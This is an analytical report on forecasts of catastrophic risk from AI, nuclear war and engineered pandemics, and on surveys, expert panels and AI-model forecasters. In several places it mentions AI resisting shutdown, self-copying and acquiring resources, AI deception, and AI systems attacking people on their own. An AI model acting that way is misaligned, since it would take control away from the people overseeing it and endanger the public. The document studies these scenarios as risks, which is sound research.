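One response to the tournament was that participants had covered too many subjects to discuss AI properly. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism.

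The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of the participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

The organisers tested four explanations for the disagreement. Lack of effort or understanding seemed unlikely, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

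The groups did not disagree mainly about the next few years either. The organisers had them look for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

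The expected effect was so small because the sceptics thought such a finding was very unlikely. It would have raised their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. A 1% chance of a 0.9-point rise is an expected movement of less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

The participants considered each crux separately, so several surprises in the same direction might have changed their minds more than any single one. They may also have been poor at predicting their own reactions. Karger knew of no good research on whether people can make such predictions.

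The third explanation, that the groups disagreed about the longer term, had better support. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

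When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Karger concluded that the groups mainly disagreed about timing. But the question also covered a wider range of outcomes, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Because the horizon and the threshold both changed, it is impossible to say how much of the new agreement came from each.

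The fourth explanation was a difference in general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in real systems.

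Readers of the results disagreed about what this difference meant. One argued that people who predict a break with the past must rely on theory, because the historical record favours their opponents by default. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records should count heavily against such arguments. The second point has some merit, but the forecasters earned those records mostly on questions about politics and economics over a year or two, where it is usually safe to assume slow change.

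### Odds and percentages

The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, and the results raised doubts about all the numbers. When asked for percentages, respondents gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures are between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'.

The organisers then asked the same people again, this time giving them a list of eight or ten events with their known odds, such as the chance of being killed by lightning. The new medians were 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause. The first is about 600,000 times lower than the original 2%, and the second 750,000 times lower than the original 5%.

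People may have a poor sense of very small probabilities. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI but put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 15%. Someone who means "very unlikely" may say 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds.

The lower figures are not necessarily better. When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose whatever was now the lowest number. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. The survey also added examples at the same time as it switched to odds, and commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about which change had more effect. To separate the two effects, one suggested giving some people a list of percentages that included very rare events, and others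 a list of odds with only common events.

Examples can also correct a mistaken estimate. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she first guessed below one in a million. After Karger told her that the figure for lightning was around 1 in 300,000, she revised her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

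By the time of the interview, nobody had repeated the test on experts or superforecasters. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect, because the experts had already formed opinions and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. A commenter replied that the effect could be much smaller and still be enormous, since if using odds had lowered the public's answers by a factor of several hundred thousand, it might still lower the superforecasters' by a factor of a thousand.

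The change of format had much less effect on the relative size of the estimates. The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. A format that shrinks every estimate by a similar factor does not change the ranking, so the order of the risks may be more reliable than any of the probabilities. But the order can still change if the format affects some risks more than others, and the effect on comparisons between AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens is unknown.

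### Who took part

The experts were volunteers, and Karger called them a convenience sample. The organisers advertised through universities, companies, blogs and groups that work on existential risk. One notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked applicants about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

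This probably raised the experts' estimates, especially for AI, which 80,000 Hours and other effective altruism organisations already treated as a top priority. Karger found it reassuring that the figures resembled those from earlier surveys of experts. But the 2008 survey had a similar selection problem, which may partly explain the agreement.

Selection could also have skewed the forecasts in other directions. Karger thought that the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster to spend months forecasting one. Three superforecasters told him they were not interested because they considered the experts wrong, which suggests that the superforecasters who did join may have been more worried than their peers. Given these possible selection effects, Karger warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' medians, since both could be too high or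 both too low.

He thought participants had put in more effort than those in any earlier study of the subject, though he would now ask fewer questions and structure the debates. For its next study, on nuclear risk, the institute surveyed about 100 experts instead of asking them to debate online for four months.

### Reciprocal scores as a sign of accuracy

The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The table compares the top fifth by reciprocal score with everyone in the same group, using the median forecast probability of extinction from AI by 2100.

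| Group | Everyone | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

If reciprocal scores indicate good judgement about the distant future, these results favour the lower figures. However, the top fifth of the experts was only five people. The superforecasters as a group scored higher than the experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their advantage may come from knowing their colleagues.

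The scores could also favour moderate views whether or not they are right. People often assume that others think as they do. Someone whose own forecast is close to the group's median will then predict that median well, while someone with an extreme forecast will miss it. The experiment with 1,500 people does not rule this out. It showed that paying people to predict a skilled group improves their short-range forecasts, but it did not show that the best predictors of a group are right about the year 2100.

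The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first questions to resolve and their views on long-run risk, so short-range accuracy has not settled the disagreement about that risk either.

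## Expert panels and AI forecasters, 2024 to 2026

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran narrower studies. It surveyed nuclear experts about nuclear war, biologists about epidemics and AI experts about AI. In September 2026 it began publishing forecasts made by AI models. A separate team asked 272 experts to compare 24 dangers from AI. Most of these studies used their own thresholds and time horizons, so combining them into a single ranking requires first working out which numbers measure the same thing.

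### Nuclear war by 2045

The institute carried out the 2024 nuclear study with the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. The researchers interviewed 13 specialists to help shape the project, then surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys a month apart, the first about how a nuclear war might start and the second about policies that might prevent one. The median participant spent nine hours on them and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

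The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045, the centenary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The median was 5% for experts, 1% for superforecasters and 10% for a sample of the American public. Participants thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but they spread the risk fairly evenly over that and four other wars: China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where most of these wars would start.

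The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, at 1.8% by 2050, or about 1.4% by 2045 if the risk is spread evenly over the years. The 2024 group gave a lower chance, 1%, of nuclear weapons killing 10 million people by 2045. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so a single forecaster could not consistently hold both views. Some superforecasters may have become less worried between the surveys, but the second group was also smaller and answered a different questionnaire. Whatever the cause, it affected the estimate more than an eightyfold change in the death threshold did, so small differences between surveys deserve little attention.

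Williams and colleagues also asked what $500 million would achieve. One proposal was a secure network through which the leaders of all nuclear-armed states could talk in a crisis. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%. The same group put the chance of governments setting it up at 15%, or 25% if someone spent $500 million on getting it adopted. The money would therefore raise the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points and lower the expected risk by 2.5%. If the risk is 5%, that is a reduction of 0.125 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people, the money would save at least 12,500 lives in expectation, for no more than $40,000 each.

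The superforecasters' medians give a much worse return. They expected the money to raise the chance of adoption from 10% to 18% and the network to cut the risk by 15%. On a 1% risk, that saves about 1,200 lives at roughly $417,000 each. Both calculations are rough because they multiply medians from separate questions, but they include what the money would achieve, which Posner's asteroid calculations left out.

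### Epidemics that people cause

The institute's 2025 biological study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, used a far lower threshold. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) It reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They forecast the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

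The median expert put that risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% assuming language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory work.

| | Nuclear study | Biological study |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people |
| Period | 2024 to 2045 | The year 2028 |
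| Experts' median | 5% | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable language models |

The nuclear forecast averages about 0.24% a year over 21 years. The epidemic forecast is about the same before language models improve and about six times higher afterwards. But an epidemic only has to kill a hundredth as many people to count, so a fair comparison needs the share of these epidemics that would go on to kill 10 million, which neither study provides. The epidemic would rank first if that share were above about one in six with capable language models, or above four in five without them.

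Neither result is much evidence about extinction risk, because both thresholds are far below the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The biological threshold is less than half of Britain's death toll from COVID-19.

### Wave 9 of the expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute returned to the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results.

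Some questions assumed a particular speed of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Experts' median | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | – | – |
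| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 4.2% | 10% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | – | 15% |

If no assumption is made about progress, AI accounts for about half of the total risk. Nuclear war or pandemics could match it only if either one accounted for nearly all of the rest.

The institute also divided each respondent's AI figure by the same person's figure for all causes. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about 67% of this century's catastrophic risk to AI, more than to all other hazards combined. In the slow scenario, the share was about 30%, so nuclear war or pandemics could rank first. People who agree about everything else could still rank the risks differently if they expect AI to advance at different speeds.

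The risk from the other hazards seems to be about the same in both scenarios. Under rapid progress, subtracting the median for AI (10%) from the median for the total (15%) leaves about 5% by 2100. Under slow progress, the 2% for AI is about 30% of the total, so the total is about 7% and the other hazards again come to about 5%. Subtracting and dividing medians is only approximate, but the similarity is odd, because one might expect rapid AI progress to make engineered pandemics and wars more likely too. Perhaps the experts did not expect that, or perhaps they did and counted the additional pandemics and wars as AI catastrophes.

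The institute asked nearly the same questions in its 2022 tournament. Its announcement of the Wave 9 results gives the experts' medians for catastrophe but not the superforecasters', so only the experts can be compared directly. The AI experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% in the tournament and 5% in Wave 9. For a catastrophe from any cause, the experts' median fell from 20% to 10%.

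Experts' estimates probably halved because different people answered. Many of the tournament's experts had come through groups that work on existential risk, and four years of fast AI progress are unlikely to have halved experts' fears. The 2026 experts' total of 10% is close to the 9% that superforecasters gave in 2022, but AI accounts for about half of the experts' total and about a quarter of the superforecasters'. The two surveys do not show whether any one group of people changed its mind.

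### Forecasts from four AI models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophic-risk forecasts by AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) says the dashboard uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

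Each model does its own research. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models choose web searches, read what they find and submit probabilities with a short rationale and a list of key sources. The process runs every week. The dashboard then reports the unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the middle two. These were the medians on 10 September 2026, with AI's share of the total worked out from them:

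| | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| AI's share | 25% | 43% | 71% | 65% |

The threshold for a catastrophe is again the death of a tenth of humanity. In the models' forecasts, most of the risk over the next 12 months comes from causes other than AI, but AI accounts for more than two-thirds of the risk by 2050. The models' forecast of AI risk is three times the Wave 9 experts' forecast for 2050 and about two and a half times theirs for 2100.

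The four models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two averaged 6% and neither can be above 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Only Opus 5 was close to the human experts' estimate of 2%.

The three similar answers would be stronger evidence if the models were independent, but two companies made all four, and models from the same company probably share training data and methods. The set of models will also change as new ones overtake old ones on the capabilities index. If a model that gives 7% replaced Opus 5, the median would probably rise even if nothing in the world had changed. To tell whether the danger has grown, a reader therefore needs to follow each model's forecasts as well as the median.

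AIRO also estimates how faster AI progress than expected would affect the risk. In September, the median forecast was that the best model would score 176 on the capabilities index by March 2027. Given a higher score, at the 75th percentile of each forecasting model's own forecast, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. The same increase would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

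### What short-range accuracy can support

The Forecasting Research Institute's case for trusting these forecasts starts with ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of AI systems and people. Some of the test's questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, while others come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

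A second test, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, gives a similar result. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot.

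The ForecastBench result has drawn more criticism. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the human scores came from one exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare those scores with newer AI forecasts, and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The complaint is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial reason to defend them. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

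Dominus (2026) pointed out that, for questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current market price, so a system can do well by copying it. By August 2026, 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test had done worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Some of their apparent parity may therefore come from both staying close to the same human estimate, the market price.

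Even without these problems, mainly specialised systems have reached parity. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. AIRO relies on general-purpose models that do their own searches. Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialised systems. That gap should close soon, but the harder problem of moving from short-term questions to long-term ones will remain.

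The strengths that make AI good at short-term questions may not help much in forecasting a catastrophe in 2050. de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI system's main advantage is speed. In half an hour it can do research that would take a person a week, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical rates and detailed analysis. That could help a lot with natural pandemics, but research cannot find a historical rate for AI catastrophes. de Neufville also found that AI forecasters are still sometimes overconfident and misapply probability.

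Ordinary accuracy scores also barely distinguish good forecasts of very small probabilities from bad ones. Suppose that each of many events has a true chance of 0.5%. A forecaster who always says 0.5% can expect a Brier score of 0.0050, and one who always says 2%, four times the true risk, can expect 0.0052. In a test that also includes elections and share prices, larger errors on those questions would hide this difference.

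AIRO's "what if" questions differ even more from the ones in these tests. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. They have probably improved, but the institute was still preparing a better test. Conditional forecasts are also hard to interpret as cause and effect. If AI scores rise faster than expected, the reason may be a race between companies or countries, which would itself make the world more dangerous, so not all of the factor of 1.42 should count as an effect of more capable AI.

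Superforecasters and AI forecasters are both particularly weak at forecasting AI progress, and the estimates in Wave 9 depended heavily on how fast AI advances. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy also did not correlate with views of long-run risk. Parity with superforecasters is therefore a reason to take the models' research and arguments seriously, but only weak support for an estimate such as 6% by 2050.

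### Are the models repeating human estimates?

A model forecasting a catastrophe decades away can find published human forecasts to copy, but no reliable market price. AIRO's medians resemble one well-known set of forecasts, from the 2022 tournament. For an AI catastrophe, the models' median probabilities were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, while the tournament's AI experts gave 0.35%, 5% and 12%. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the models gave 19% and the tournament's experts 20%.

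These similarities do not prove that the models copied, because their figures are also fairly close to the Wave 9 experts' estimates for a world with rapid AI progress. A model that predicted such progress could have produced them independently. Models that simply repeated the newest expert survey would have given 2% for 2050, not 6%.

Reading the sources each model lists could help show whether its forecasts relied on human estimates. A better test would be to generate new forecasts with every page that contains a human estimate hidden, although the tournament's results are probably also in the models' training data. Until someone settles the question, AIRO's agreement with the 2022 experts should not count as independent support for the experts' estimates. Aird gave the same warning about human authors who had read one another's estimates.

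### A million deaths or $100 billion

The highest recent figures come from a study with a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method in late 2025 to have 272 AI experts rate 24 kinds of harm from AI over three rounds. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100% among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

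"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional precautions. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, in order.

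| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

The Wave 9 experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 only a 0.3% chance, compared with the Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Most of the gap probably comes from the threshold. Wave 9 required the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. That is 800 times the death toll needed in the Delphi study, where $100 billion in financial losses alone would also qualify. In Wave 9, experts expected the FBI to report $25 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progressed slowly. At that rate, reported American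 losses would pass $100 billion in a little over three years. Not all of that crime involves AI, but losses could clearly reach $100 billion without threatening humanity's survival.

Results from another Wave 9 question with the same financial threshold support this explanation. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least $100 billion in damage or kills at least 50 people. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and a 25% chance that, if it happened, it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031, in the same range as the most severe risks in the Delphi study. On this question, the superforecasters gave a higher chance by 2050 than the experts did, at 70%, and the public gave 35%.

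Another difference is that Saeri and colleagues report means, which may make their figures higher than the Wave 9 medians. They warn that the severity levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. Permanent authoritarian rule, one of their examples of catastrophic harm, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Saeri and colleagues caution against reading their results as a high probability that at least one of the 18 risks will happen, because one disaster could belong to several categories and one cause could set off several disasters. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10% chance of each, would wrongly give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

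The study is more useful for comparing dangers within AI than for comparing AI with nuclear war. Its ranking changes when the experts assume that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from competition then falls from 16.6% to about 7%. Dangerous capabilities and weapons each fall to 12%, level with environmental harm, which was not among the five most severe risks before. A list of the worst dangers under current policies is therefore a poor guide to which dangers would remain after these precautions. A larger fall does not necessarily mean that precautions work better against that risk, since risks that start higher have further to fall.

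### When AI helps to cause a pandemic or a war

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits two of their categories. Comparisons between AI, pandemics and nuclear war have the same problem of overlap. In the invented example below, a catastrophe can happen in five mutually exclusive ways.

| Route to catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| An AI system attacks people on its own | 1% |
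| Terrorists use AI to make a pathogen | 1% |
| An error by an AI system starts a nuclear war | 1% |
| A pandemic begins without any help from AI | 0.5% |
| A nuclear war begins without any help from AI | 1.5% |

An analyst who classifies disasters by what kills people would rank nuclear war first at 2.5%, pandemics second at 1.5% and AI last at 1%. Another analyst with the same view of how the world works might put every disaster that needed AI under AI, which would rank AI first at 3%, nuclear war second at 1.5% and pandemics last at 0.5%. Both analysts' estimates add up to 5%. A third analyst who listed disasters that fit two headings under both would get entries that add up to 7%, because those disasters would be counted twice.

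Recent surveys have tried to settle through their wording which catastrophes count as caused by AI. AIRO asks about catastrophes in which AI was the "proximate cause", meaning roughly the most immediate one, and Wave 9 asked about catastrophes directly caused by AI. These phrases probably exclude a nuclear war that begins because AI has made governments more suspicious of each other. It is less clear whether they include a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus, since one forecaster might blame the AI and another the terrorists.

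The explanations in Wave 9 show that experts interpreted the problem differently. Some who attributed most of the danger to AI argued that it was becoming involved in so many routes to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right. If the four models in AIRO interpreted "proximate cause" more broadly than the experts interpreted "directly caused", part of the gap between 6% and 2% would be a difference in labelling.

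Researchers could instead ask experts how much lower the risk would be without the AI. The biological study comes close to this. Its median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. If those abilities caused the whole increase, AI would account for 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points, or 80% of the risk. A survey that asked only about proximate causes might attribute the same epidemics entirely to biology.

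This method avoids having to choose a single cause, but the shares it produces may not add up to 100%. For example, an AI-assisted attack may need both a capable model and a laboratory willing to make the pathogen's DNA. Removing either one would prevent the attack, so all of the risk could be attributed to each.

For a funder, the label matters less than which routes a precaution would block. In the invented example, a supplier that checks DNA orders might stop a deliberate attack whether or not the attackers had used AI. A developer that prevents its model from helping to design pathogens would affect only the 1% from AI-assisted terrorism. Neither would prevent an AI error from starting a nuclear war.

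## Which forecasts can be checked, and how they did

Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, but many of the people who made them also answered questions about the next few years, and some forecasts are now at least a decade old.

### The tournament's first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with what happened. The questions covered AI, nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

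Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

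Individual participants did not beat two rules that need no expertise, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend will continue. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Suppose forecasters are asked whether a nuclear attack will happen within two years. The no-change rule puts the chance at zero. If there is no attack, the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and a forecaster who said 2% gets 0.0004, which is slightly worse. A rule that always puts the chance of disaster at zero will therefore score better than a careful forecaster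 until the first disaster happens.

The largest errors were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems actually achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
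| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For each of the four results, the experts gave a probability between two and four times as high as the superforecasters'. Together, the results clearly favour the experts' view of AI progress, but by much less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying them assumes that the results are independent, and they are not, because language models that improve quickly will do better on all four tests.

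Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

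The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, which helps explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. It also suggests that the experts did better on AI, where change was fast, partly because they expected fast change in technology generally.

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-range forecasts would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. They divided the participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

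Short-range skill may still matter for long-range forecasting. The test covered only 38 questions, and luck can easily change the order of people with close scores, so a modest link could have gone undetected. For now, these scores support neither the view that AI is very dangerous nor the view that the danger is tiny.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

More recent forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviews 18 months of predictions, including his own. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He finds that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

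| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

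Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most other people's. The largest miss was on unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem like the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%.

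He traces his errors to two causes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% looks small, but it is a doubling, just like a rise from 10% to 20%.

Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of forecasts for AI benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Respondents were forecasting only a year ahead, which probably made them more accurate.

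Forecasters also did better on AI's effects than on its abilities. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading developers by the end of 2026 may be too high.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so his review is less systematic than the tournament's scoring. But in both, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than experts did. An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy also found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

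### From faster progress to greater danger

An AI catastrophe requires both AI systems capable enough to cause one and a failure to control them or to stop people from misusing them. Benchmark results provide much more evidence about the first condition than about the second.

Carlsmith's chain of probabilities shows how much the first condition can change an estimate. Increasing its first step, the chance that developers can build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, from 65% to 95% would raise the total from about 14% to about 20%. But someone who gave low probabilities to the later steps would still get a low total. If those steps multiplied to 0.1% instead of Carlsmith's 21%, the total would be only 0.1% even if powerful AI were certain.

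The superforecasters' answers after the tournament follow the same pattern. Hadshar reports that their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. That is still half the 2% that AI experts gave without this assumption, so the two groups disagree about what powerful AI would do as well as when it will arrive.

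Speed may matter more than this. The question did not distinguish an arrival in 2030 from one in 2069, although the earlier date leaves far less time for safety research and new laws. The experts in the 2026 survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid, so most of them evidently see speed itself as a danger.

A person who expected very fast progress and thought AI would be easy to control would have done well on every benchmark question. An AI system's medal in mathematics is no evidence about its goals, who gives it orders or how well people could defend themselves against it.

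The superforecasters' errors should therefore reduce confidence in their dates and in the risk estimates that depend on them. Their 0.73% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is an obvious candidate for revision, because their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060. The errors are weaker evidence against their view that killing most of humanity would be hard even for a very capable AI.

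### The 2008 survey after 18 years

About a fifth of the period covered by the 2008 Oxford survey has passed. Sandberg and Bostrom asked only about the whole period to 2100, so checking the forecasts now requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. The table uses the same risk for every year, which is reasonable for natural pandemics but too high for AI and nanotechnology in the early years.

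| Disaster that kills at least one million people | Median in 2008, by 2100 | Implied chance by the end of 2026 | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 17% | Yes, if COVID-19 had a natural origin |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 7% | No |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 7% | No, unless COVID-19 was engineered |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 6% | No |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 3% | No |
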